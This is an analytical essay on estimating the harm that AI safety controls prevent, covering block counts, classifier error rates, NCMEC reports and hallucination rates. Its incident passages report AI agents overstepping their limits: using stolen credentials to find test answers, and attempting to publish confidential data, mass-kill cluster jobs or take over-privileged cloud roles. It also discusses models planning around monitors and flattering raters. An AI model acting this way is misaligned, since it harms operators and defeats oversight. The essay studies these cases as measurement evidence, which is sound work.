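# Measuring the harm that AI safety measures prevent, and why paper counts and press coverage mislead

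## What "harm prevented" means and why it cannot be counted directly

The harm that a safety measure prevents is the harm that would have occurred without it, minus the harm that occurred with it. Road-safety agencies have estimated this quantity for seat belts and air bags for decades. Companies now take safety measures for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. They run software that checks a chatbot's answers before a customer sees them, limit what AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) may do, and pay people to approve an AI system's decisions. These companies, and the regulators and funders around them, would like to know how much harm the measures prevent, if only to decide where to spend money next. That figure is hard to get, so many people use things that are easier to count, such as papers on AI safety or press coverage of AI accidents.

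### Controls, papers and policies

A deployed control is a safety measure applied to an AI system in real use. Examples include a content filter that checks each message to a chatbot and blocks requests for bomb-making instructions, a permission check that stops a coding agent from deleting files outside its project folder, and a nurse who reads every AI-drafted letter to a patient before it goes out.

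A paper about a content filter prevents no harm until somebody puts the filter in front of real users, even if the paper describes a better filter, reports tests and comes with free code. The same goes for policies. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, documents that describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that the practical effect of these frameworks depends on how well companies carry them out. Companies sometimes do carry them out. Several developers added stronger safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out dangerous capabilities, and those safeguards could start preventing harm once they went live.

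Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal to a real user counts as a control, just as a filter does. An operator can test a filter by switching it off for a day and seeing what changes. Because nobody can switch off a model's training, measuring its effect requires a second version of the model without the refusal training.

### Why a successful control leaves nothing to count

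The counterfactual is what would have happened without the control. Suppose a filter blocks a message that asks how to pick a particular lock. The sender may be a burglar, a locked-out tenant or a novelist. A burglar may find the same instructions on a video site, or try the lock and fail. The filter's log records the blocked message but not the sender's purpose or what they did next, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the message had got through.

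Accident researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *Human error*, a medical-journal article on why mistakes reach patients, the psychologist James Reason (2000) borrowed the organisational theorist Karl Weick's description of reliability as "a dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep making small adjustments to hold things steady, and a non-event because good outcomes seldom draw notice. As a result, a precaution that works can look unnecessary.

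Tests of AI agents can measure prevented harm on a small scale. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports separately how often an agent attempted a forbidden action and how often the action took effect. In one of the harder test conditions, Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, attempted a violation in 82% of runs. Checks outside the model stopped half of these attempts, so violations took effect in 41% of runs. Counting only the violations that took effect would halve the estimate of the danger, and if the checks had stopped every attempt, the estimate would be zero.

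The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a cleaner version of the problem and a way round it. Its database covers fatal crashes only. If a seat belt saves the one person who would have died, the crash never enters the database. Lives saved "cannot simply be counted", as Glassbrenner wrote in a paper on the method, so the agency infers them from the people who died anyway. NHTSA's *Lives Saved FAQs* (2009) give this formula:

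lives saved = E × F / (1 − E)

F is the number of people who died while wearing a belt. E is the belt's effectiveness, the proportion by which it cuts the chance of dying in a potentially fatal crash. Let D be the number of belted people who would have died without a belt. With belts, D × (1 − E) of them die, and that number is F. So D equals F / (1 − E), and lives saved are D minus F, which simplifies to the formula above. In 2007, 760 belted drivers died in passenger cars without a frontal air bag. Belts in that seat are 48% effective, which gives 702 lives saved.

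This works because road safety has a good count of the harm that the control failed to prevent, and because NHTSA's researchers measured E by comparing belted and unbelted occupants in similar crashes. The result depends heavily on E. NHTSA's estimates run from 19% for a lap belt in the front middle seat of a car to 73% for a lap-and-shoulder belt in the back of a light truck or van. For the same 760 deaths, the formula gives about 178 lives saved at 19% and about 2,055 at 73%.

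### A formula for AI controls

An AI operator seldom has a good count of the harm that got through, but it usually does know how many answers its chatbot gave or how many actions its agent took. So it makes sense to work forward from those:

**harm prevented = N × p × r × h × s − C**

The table defines each letter and gives its value in an invented example, a company chatbot with a second program that checks its answers. The last column is a rough judgement of what an operator can find out without a special study.

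| Letter | Meaning | Invented example | What the operator usually knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Exposure: the number of occasions on which harm could arise | 1,000,000 answers | Known from its own logs |
| p | Prevalence: the share of those occasions that are in fact dangerous or wrong | 2% | Known roughly, if people grade a random sample |
| r | The share of dangerous occasions that the control stops and nothing else would have stopped | 60% | Test results for the control alone, seldom the overlap with other safeguards |
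| h | The chance that an unstopped one does harm | 5% | Mostly a guess |
| s | Severity: how bad the harm is on average | 40 dollars | Mostly a guess |
| C | The harm that the control itself causes | 9,800 dollars | Known only if somebody grades what the control blocked |

Of the million answers, 20,000 are wrong. The checker catches 60% of them, and for simplicity this example assumes that nothing else would have. The company can truthfully announce "12,000 hallucinations caught", a hallucination being a false statement that a language model presents as fact. But customers would have acted on only 5% of those 12,000 answers, causing 600 harms at 40 dollars each, so the checker has prevented 24,000 dollars of loss. It has also withheld 9,800 correct answers, 1% of all the correct ones, and each one withheld cost a customer a dollar's worth of time. The net benefit is 14,200 dollars, a little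 over a dollar for each hallucination caught.

The r and the h are the easiest letters to get wrong, because both concern events that the control did stop. Estimates of r can go wrong when safeguards overlap. NHTSA puts the effectiveness of a frontal air bag at 14% for an unbelted driver and 11% for a belted one, and the 11% applies only to deaths that the belt fails to prevent. Belt and bag together are 54% effective, less than the 62% you would get by adding the belt's 48% to the bag's 14%. AI companies also combine safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering both its inputs and its outputs. If the team behind each layer claims every event that its layer could have stopped, the company counts the same prevented harm two or three times.

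The trouble with h is that most errors cause no harm. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice does not normally lead to a bad outcome, because that requires holes in many slices to line up for a moment. For example, a customer who reads a chatbot's wrong refund date may think it looks odd and check the contract. An analyst can count that customer's good sense under r or h, but not both.

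The average in s can also mislead. Six hundred harms of 40 dollars each have the same average cost as 599 that cost nothing and one that costs 24,000 dollars. In the second case, someone who examined a sample of 100 would probably miss the expensive one.

C must be in the same unit as the other terms, and leaving it out makes the control look better than it is. *AgentGuard* (2026) measured it for a coding agent. The researchers ran the agent 300 times over 100 tasks with a set of guardrails (rules that restrict what an agent may do) and compared the runs with what the agent did without them. Three reviewers found 129 safety gains, cases where the guardrails prevented an abnormal action that the unguarded agent took, and 32 adverse effects. In 25 of the adverse effects, harmless work went undone; in 6, the guardrails introduced abnormal behaviour that the unguarded agent had not shown; one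 case had both. This comparison is a real counterfactual, which is possible when the same task can be run twice. But subtracting 32 from 129 would not give the harm prevented, because the reviewers classified the effects without estimating how much harm each one involved, so an unfinished chore counts the same as a wiped disk.

C should also include displacement, which is harm that a control moves to another place, tool or time without removing it. Suppose 100 of the 600 chatbot customers got no answer, asked a rival chatbot with no checker, and acted on the same wrong answer. Their losses of 4,000 dollars still happened, so the 14,200 dollars falls to 10,200. Deliberate misuse is probably displaced more than honest error, because the person has a reason to keep looking. Bengio and colleagues note that people can download open-weight models, whose internal parameters are public, and run them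 outside any monitored environment. A company that blocks a fraudster can see the block in its logs, but not what the fraudster then does with such a model on their own laptop.

### What the unknown inputs do to the answer

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are hard to estimate. If h in the invented example is 2% instead of 5%, the checker prevents 9,600 dollars in losses, less than the 9,800 dollars it cost in withheld answers, so it does slight net harm. If h is 10%, the net benefit is 38,200 dollars. The announced result is "12,000 hallucinations caught" in every case. Few companies could say whether 2% or 10% is closer to the truth for their own customers, because they would have to find out what people did with the answers they received.

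Overlap with other safeguards matters about as much. If a later citation checker would have caught half of those 12,000 errors, r is 30% and the net benefit falls to 2,200 dollars.

A control can lose most of its value when the system it guards improves, because the prevalence of errors falls. Suppose the developer ships a better model and the share of wrong answers halves to 1%. The checker is as good as before, but it has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct answers to withhold, so the net benefit falls from 14,200 dollars to 2,100. Operators therefore need to measure p again, in live use, with each new model. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses when researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions.

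When the danger comes from people trying to cause harm, r depends on how hard they try. Tests of filters usually measure single attempts, but attackers don't stop at one. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the success rate of skilled attackers against the safeguards of recent models at around half when they had ten attempts. If we simplify by assuming that each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. On that assumption, the same safeguard stops about 93% of attempts but only about 50% of attackers who try ten times. The second figure is the better one for estimating harm prevented, because an attacker who succeeds on the eighth try can still cause harm.

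### From papers to outcomes

Several steps lie between a research idea and a harm that does not happen, and people take measurements at every step. In the example of the invented chatbot, the first step is activity, in which researchers publish papers on spotting false answers and engineers build tools from them. The output is a control in service, here the checker that the company installs. A process measure then records what a system or a person did, such as the 12,000 errors flagged. Finally, an outcome measure records what happened to people or property, here how many customers lost money and how much.

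Any step can fail. Perhaps nobody builds on the paper, or the company buys the tool but leaves it switched off, or the checker flags errors that no customer would have believed. A measure taken early in the chain is therefore a proxy, a quantity that people measure because the one that matters is hard to measure.

Proxies are not bad in themselves, and outcomes have drawbacks too, since they can be rare, slow to appear and the result of many causes at once. Seat-belt use is a process measure, a proxy that records what drivers did. Because NHTSA has measured how belts affect survival, it can estimate how many more lives each extra percentage point of belt use saves. For most AI controls, no one has measured how errors flagged relate to customers harmed. Measures further back along the chain have more unmeasured steps between them and the harm, and a paper count is at the very beginning.

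Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for raising it. Suppose the chatbot company pays a bonus for errors caught. The team can earn it without cheating by making the checker stricter. Say the checker now catches 65% of wrong answers and also withholds 3% of correct ones. The count of hallucinations caught rises to 13,000, so the team earns its bonus. The prevented losses rise to 26,000 dollars, but the withheld correct answers now cost 29,400 dollars. The checker's net effect has gone from a benefit of 14,200 dollars to a loss of 3,400 dollars.

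AI training has a similar problem. Developers often train models on human ratings, but Bengio and colleagues describe approval as a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, because models can learn to flatter users to get good ratings. They also report research on monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. If developers train a model against a monitor's scores, the model's reasoning can become a less reliable guide to its behaviour while the scores still look good. This is a particular problem for measuring harm prevented, because alarms would also fall if a control were working.

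### How much evidence there is from real use

In vehicle safety, most of the inputs needed to estimate prevented harm exist. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, federal standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths in the United States between 1968 and 2019. The agency values the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion. The underlying cost-benefit study, by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), combines separate reports on the standards' costs and effects. The benefits would very likely still far exceed the costs if one disputed the value assigned to a life or any single effectiveness figure.

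No one can do this yet for AI. Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of risk-management practices "remains limited", and say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring is one reason it is hard to tell how far current practices reduce risk. In NHTSA's terms, F is missing. They also report a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity (s) and prevalence (p) of emerging risks, and on how far anyone can reduce those risks in real-world settings. They call the limited evidence on how well technical safeguards work across diverse real uses a key challenge for policymakers, and add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

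The same paper describes content filters as a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, and confining an agent to a closed-off environment as an effective way to limit the damage it can do. This seems slightly at odds with the general verdict. The most likely explanation is that filters do well at stopping bad content, which researchers can test, while the amount of harm this prevents across millions of ordinary users remains mostly unmeasured. On that reading, "effective" describes only part of r.

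The November 2025 update attributes the gap to developers releasing models so quickly that it is difficult to evaluate a safeguard under realistic conditions and collect systematic data on it, while attackers keep changing their methods. A year-long study may describe a control on a model that the company has since retired. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, concludes more harshly that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do, and that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to use it. This is a fair argument for acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two controls, which is where an estimate of harm prevented would be most useful.

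That same month, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models used stolen or compromised credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The incident added to the panel's worries. Its response left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported in September. Seat belts don't have this problem because car crashes don't adapt to them. If agents learn to plan around their controls, r will fall with each more capable model, and a figure from last year's tests will overstate what the control prevents now.

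## Counts of blocked actions

The block count, the number of times a control stopped something, is the easiest figure for the operator of an AI agent to get because the control logs each block. Companies sometimes offer it as a measure of protection, but whether it is one depends largely on how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough about one of its controls to make a rough estimate.

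### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user before doing either. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company worried that people had stopped reading them. Auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier, a second language model that judges a proposed action before it runs. In August Anthropic began to make auto mode the default.

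Most actions never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first checks for a user-written rule that allows or forbids the action, which usually settles the matter. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files. Programmers can generally undo such edits through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project folder. Auto mode also suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the check.

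The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. The second runs only if the first flags the action, and in it the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision.

After a denial, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. An unattended run has no user to prompt, so in March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

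### What the test figures imply

Anthropic's March post gives a false-block rate (the share of harmless actions that the control stops) of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as running one command. The miss rate was 17% on 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

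The classifier missed nine of the 52 cases of overreach, or 17%. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

Someone reading a log of blocks wants to know how likely it is that a blocked action was dangerous. That depends on how common dangerous actions are, which Anthropic has not published. The table applies the March rates to a million tool calls, using three guesses for how common they are.

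| Share of calls that are dangerous | Dangerous calls | Right blocks | Wrong blocks | Total blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 12,260 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 4,826 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 4,083 | 2% |

If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 830 blocks are correct and about 4,000 are mistaken, so only 17% of blocks stop a dangerous call. (The miss rate is also 17%, but this is a coincidence.) If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, only 2% of blocks stop a dangerous call. Dangerous calls are ten times rarer in the second case, but the number of blocks is only 15% lower, so an operator who watched only that number would see little change.

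The small sample of 52 adds little uncertainty to the share of blocks that are correct. If 1 in 1,000 calls is dangerous, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% lowers that share only from 19% to 15%. The false-block rate matters more. It is based on about 40 blocks, and Anthropic does not explain how it established that all 10,000 calls were harmless. If ten of them were dangerous and the classifier stopped eight of those, the false-block rate would be nearer 0.3% and the share of correct blocks about 21%.

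In principle an operator could work backwards from the block count to the prevalence. Let B be the share of all calls that the control blocks, f the false-block rate, m the miss rate and p the prevalence. Then B = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, which rearranges to

p = (B − f) / (1 − m − f)

With 4,826 blocks in a million calls, a false positive rate (f) of 0.4% and a miss rate (m) of 17%, the estimated prevalence of harmful calls (p) is 0.1%, which is correct. With f at 0.3%, the estimate more than doubles to about 0.22%, and with f at 0.5% it is negative. A test that blocked 40 of 10,000 harmless calls would be consistent with f at either 0.3% or 0.5%, so an operator can learn almost nothing about prevalence this way.

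A high share of right blocks doesn't prove that a control is good either. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, so dangerous actions were common. Auto mode's classifier made 27 right blocks and 22 wrong ones, and it missed 115 dangerous actions. More than half of its blocks were right, far more than 17%, but it let through about four in five of the dangerous actions.

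Sometimes an agent proposes nothing that should be blocked. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports 288 test runs in which Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never proposed an unauthorised action. The guard under test made no denials, so the researchers could not measure how well it works. The true rate of unauthorised proposals could still be about 1 in 100, and perhaps higher because the runs reused the same 24 tasks. An operator whose log shows no blocks can't tell from the log whether the agent is behaving or the control is missing things.

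### Why OpenAI tests safety on invented cases

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a similar control in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can read, change or contact. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request.

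In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and Auto-review checked the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

Trębacz and colleagues measured usability on real traffic. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, and the researchers counted the rest as friction. They measured safety on synthetic cases, dangerous situations they had wholly or partly made up, because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few real ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a company would have to examine 520,000 actions to find as many cases as Anthropic's 52. Seven denials would be too few to estimate a miss rate, even if people had graded every one.

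On synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those that resulted from instructions planted by an attacker. Such cases are plentiful, and the researchers mostly know which ones are dangerous. When they added further categories of attack, such as destructive deletions, the denial rate for attacks fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. They attributed most of the extra misses to actions that weren't serious enough to deny, and other researchers often agreed. So even in a synthetic test, the miss rate depends on what people decide to count as dangerous.

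Invented cases can also be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, against 17% of the real overreach. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different kinds of danger, but I expect real overreach to be harder to catch, since an agent that is trying to help can look reasonable while it goes too far. Synthetic tests also can't show how common dangerous actions are in real use, and we need to know that to turn a miss rate into a number of dangerous actions stopped.

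A two-stage classifier can reduce the work of finding real cases. Anthropic's first stage alone has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-block rate of 8.5%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, it would flag about 86,000 calls in a million, of which 934, or roughly 1 in 90, would be dangerous. Grading 5,000 random calls would turn up about five dangerous ones, while grading 5,000 flagged calls would turn up about 54. Grading flagged calls would still overlook whatever the first stage misses, but it would reveal mistakes by the second stage, which no block count includes.

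### How the count can rise when harm prevented does not

The simplest way to raise a block count is to block more harmless actions. If Anthropic blocked actions based on the first pass alone, the count in the example would rise from 4,826 to about 86,000, but correct blocks would rise only from 830 to 934.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a test that separates correct blocks from mistaken ones. They wrote 102 coding tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same files, request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a mistake. TS-Guard, a model that scores an agent's commands for risk, blocked the harmful command in nine of the dangerous tasks and also blocked nine of the twins. With TS-Guard, 94.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, against 71.6% with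 no approval step, although each system ran each task only once. A log of its 18 blocks would still look like some protection.

In the same experiment, one change reduced both wrong blocks and harm. An approver model that judged from the text of the conversation blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins, and harm still occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks. When Wu and colleagues first ran each command in a protected copy of the workspace and showed the same model the command's effects, it blocked only one twin, and harm fell to 7.8%. A ranking by the number of twins blocked would put the first control well ahead, even though it allowed more harm.

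Correctly blocking an action can also leave legitimate work undone, as happened in 29 of the 129 safety gains in *AgentGuard*. Wu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on a separate set of 682 tasks. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without approval, but the share that the agent completed safely fell from 57.4% to 44.0%. That is about 33 fewer harmful outcomes and 91 fewer safe completions. They ran auto mode with other companies' models and inside a different program from the unguarded agent, so the check may not account for all of the difference.

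Repeated attempts at one action also inflate the count. An agent that meets a denial may try a slightly different command for the same purpose, and the log counts each denial separately. The change to unattended runs makes this worse because the agent no longer stops at the third denial in a row. Anthropic's block count could jump after that change even if agents were trying to do the same things as before. A later attempt may also succeed, as happens with attackers who keep trying, and then the earlier blocks add to the count without having prevented anything. Counting distinct goals would be better than counting denials, though somebody would have to decide which commands share a goal.

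Some blocked actions would have done no harm. By default, auto mode blocks certain commands that delete a whole folder when the classifier can't tell which folder, because the command refers to it by a variable. The agent can clear the block by writing out the path, and the deletion goes ahead. This precaution is sensible and will occasionally save somebody's work, but most of these blocks probably end with the same folder deleted. Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's server fails to return a verdict, for instance because the check timed out. Unless the operator filters out these denials, a server fault will look like a surge in dangerous actions.

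Finally, another safeguard might have stopped the event anyway. Code hosting sites usually let a team protect its main branch, the official copy of the code, from forced overwriting. If auto mode blocks a forced overwrite of a protected branch, the log records a correct block, but the host would have refused the command. To allow for this overlap when estimating r in the harm formula, the operator could replay a sample of blocked commands in a copy of the system with the other safeguards running and see which succeed.

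### Attempts and completed violations

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports tests of Llama 3.1 as an agent in a simulated bank, which limited each transfer to 1,000 dollars and banned splitting larger sums. In runs that required some arithmetic first, the agent attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time with blocking on, and completed one 41% of the time with blocking off. Because these rates come from two different set-ups, they don't show that blocking stopped half of the attempts.

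On these figures, a bank that counted runs with a block would report 82 in every 100, but removing the check would have led to 41 violations. The count is therefore twice the number of violations prevented, and it doesn't measure whether a violation would cost money.

Attempts are still worth recording, since an agent that keeps trying is a worry if the guardrail ever fails. But the gap between 82% and 41% is odd, because the researchers gave the agent the same information in both set-ups and removed the randomness from its output, which should have produced the same attempts. Yet in their printed example, the agent tries one transfer of 2,000 dollars with blocking on and two of 1,000 with blocking off. This makes the factor of two shaky, and it comes from one model in one invented bank. The design is still more informative than a log, because it includes runs without blocking.

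### Denials at Gusto and three incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, uses block counts and individual blocks as evidence. It also has stronger evidence, including an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands that researchers had planted. The arguments from blocks should be tested separately because any company that logs blocked actions can make them.

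At Gusto, a customer that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic calls this evidence that the control is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Suppose that Gusto's agents never attempted anything dangerous, and that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls, as in the March test. The chance of at least one denial in a session of n calls is then 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which reaches 10% at about 26 calls. That isn't a long session, since the unguarded runs in *AgentGuard* averaged 22 calls. So a control that prevented nothing at Gusto would produce a denial rate of roughly 10%.

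This doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, Gusto's settings may differ, and false blocks may cluster in a few sessions. Auto mode may also have added checks to some sessions that would otherwise have had none, since Anthropic says that tired engineers at Gusto were starting to bypass permission checks entirely.

Gusto could make the 10% good evidence by having a sample of denials graded. It could take 100 denials at random, mix them with actions that the classifier allowed, and ask engineers who know the systems to judge each one without knowing the classifier's decision. A hundred denials would be enough to distinguish a 17% share of correct blocks from a 2% share. Recording how often users later let a blocked action through would be easier but less reliable, because users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's August figure.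 To test the claim about not slowing legitimate tasks, Gusto would need to measure what happened after each denial. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of its denials, and Gusto could publish the equivalent figure.

Anthropic also describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In the first, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of computing on a shared cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account.

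These are better evidence than the 10%, since a reader can see what would have gone wrong. They also help assess a fair objection to the base-rate arithmetic, that a few right blocks can outweigh thousands of wrong ones. If 300 GPUs had lost a day's work at an invented price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour, the loss would have been 21,600 dollars. That is more than the 4,000 wrong blocks in the earlier example would cost at five dollars each, and a wrong block usually just makes the agent retry once.

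But Anthropic chose the three cases, and it does not report how many sessions they came from or what the classifier missed in the same period. The harm was also more immediate in some cases than in others. Publishing a confidential report does damage as soon as someone reads it, whereas a role with overly broad permissions does damage only if somebody misuses it. Other safeguards might also have limited the harm, since training jobs often save their progress at intervals and a cluster can refuse mass deletions from an ordinary account.

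For the incidents to be good evidence, Anthropic would need to publish every serious block over a fixed period, the number of sessions, and an estimate of what the other safeguards would have done in each case. It already keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, such as deleting remote branches and uploading an engineer's access token to a cluster. Comparing the rate of such entries per session before and after auto mode would help, as long as the models and the work had not changed much. Anthropic's August post compares flagged sessions under manual approval and under auto mode, which is closer to the evidence needed than a list of successes.

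### Reports to the US child-exploitation hotline

Flag counts can mislead on a much larger scale than one company's log. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the hotline where American platforms must report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data for training AI models. Those reports account for about three-quarters of the increase from 2024.

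Amazon's safety control compared files with a database of known abuse images, and the company removed the matches before training. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a spokesperson said that none of the reported material came from an AI model and that Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", with a high percentage of false positives. That threshold makes sense for Amazon, because dropping a harmless picture from an enormous training set does almost no harm, while leaving in a picture of real abuse is serious. A company that reasons this way will flag a very large number of files, and the count will mostly reflect its caution.

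The burden fell on NCMEC, which received about 3,000 such reports a day on average. The reports contained no information about offenders or victims that police could act on. Any harm the scan prevented was prevented by removing the images, and would have been prevented even if Amazon had filed no reports. Counting the confirmed images among the matches would be a first step toward estimating the harm prevented, but Amazon did not give the percentage of false positives.

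The hotline's reporting form added to the confusion. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the form had a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies ticked both for images made by a model and for old images found in training data. Many people had read Amazon's reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-made abuse images, but she concluded in January 2026 that there were very few reports of such images.

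NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published two months later, gives a fuller breakdown. Excluding Amazon's reports, more than 7,000 involved users making or possessing AI-generated material, more than 30,000 involved attempts to make it from uploaded images and text prompts, and more than 145,000 involved people using AI tools to alter abuse files. About 133,000 more had too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was used. In all, the reports outside Amazon's came to about 330,000, nearly five times the total for 2024. So misuse probably did grow, though the number of reports also rises when companies look harder.

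NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved in early 2026 and now lead to more referrals that police can use. If the 2026 total falls, better reporting by one company may explain much of the drop.

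## Caught hallucinations and how bad they would have been

A caught hallucination is one that a control stopped before anyone relied on it. The harm it would have done is harder to assess than that of a blocked command, which an engineer can replay in a copy of the system. Somebody first has to establish that the answer is wrong, and then work out what the person who asked would have done with it. AI companies publish a good deal about how often their models make false statements, but very little about the consequences.

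### Finding the wrong answers

The usual method is to draw a random sample of real answers and check each one against a source, such as the company's own documents or a web search. If a reviewer checks 1,000 answers and finds 20 wrong, the estimated prevalence is 2%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the sample, runs from 1.3% to 3.1%. In a million answers, that would be 13,000 to 31,000 wrong ones. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks.

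An operator that already runs a checker needs a sample of the answers the checker flagged, to see how many flags were right, and a sample of the answers it let through, to see what it missed. The second sample has to be much bigger. If 0.8% of the answers that got through are wrong, a reviewer must read about 12,500 of them to find 100 errors.

People are slow at grading answers, so companies often use a second language model as the grader. Its wrong flags inflate the estimate of how many answers are wrong, just as wrong blocks inflate a block count. For example, if 2% of answers are wrong and the grader flags 90% of those plus 1% of the correct answers, the estimate will be 2.8%. People can correct this by rechecking some of the flagged answers, as long as they agree with one another.

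They also have to agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, separates factual hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, from input hallucinations, which are false statements about material such as a document the user supplied. A company whose chatbot answers questions about its own contracts should care most about input hallucinations. They are also easier to check, because the reviewer has the source.

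### Four rates with one name

OpenAI tested the factual accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on real ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). After removing identifying details, it measured how often Astra made any factual error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns against reading these results as production error rates, because it expects the rates to be much lower in ordinary use. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which are the ones they were most likely to act on.

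OpenAI came closer to measuring the error rate in real traffic with an older model, GPT-5.2. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that the company used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access grade the responses. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can be right because a response contains many claims. If each response has about seven claims and errors occur at random, 0.8% per claim comes to nearly 6% per response. A company that applied the claim rate to a million responses would expect 8,000 faulty ones instead of 58,000.

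OpenAI's announcement post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives an "internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI lists it under alignment, next to a passage about misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, so it probably measures something like a model saying it can open a file when it can't, rather than errors about the world. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Astra's rate was 4.2% when the post first went up, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is as large as the result itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a confidence interval of about 3% to 6% on 500 items, and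 about 3.7% to 4.8% on 5,000.

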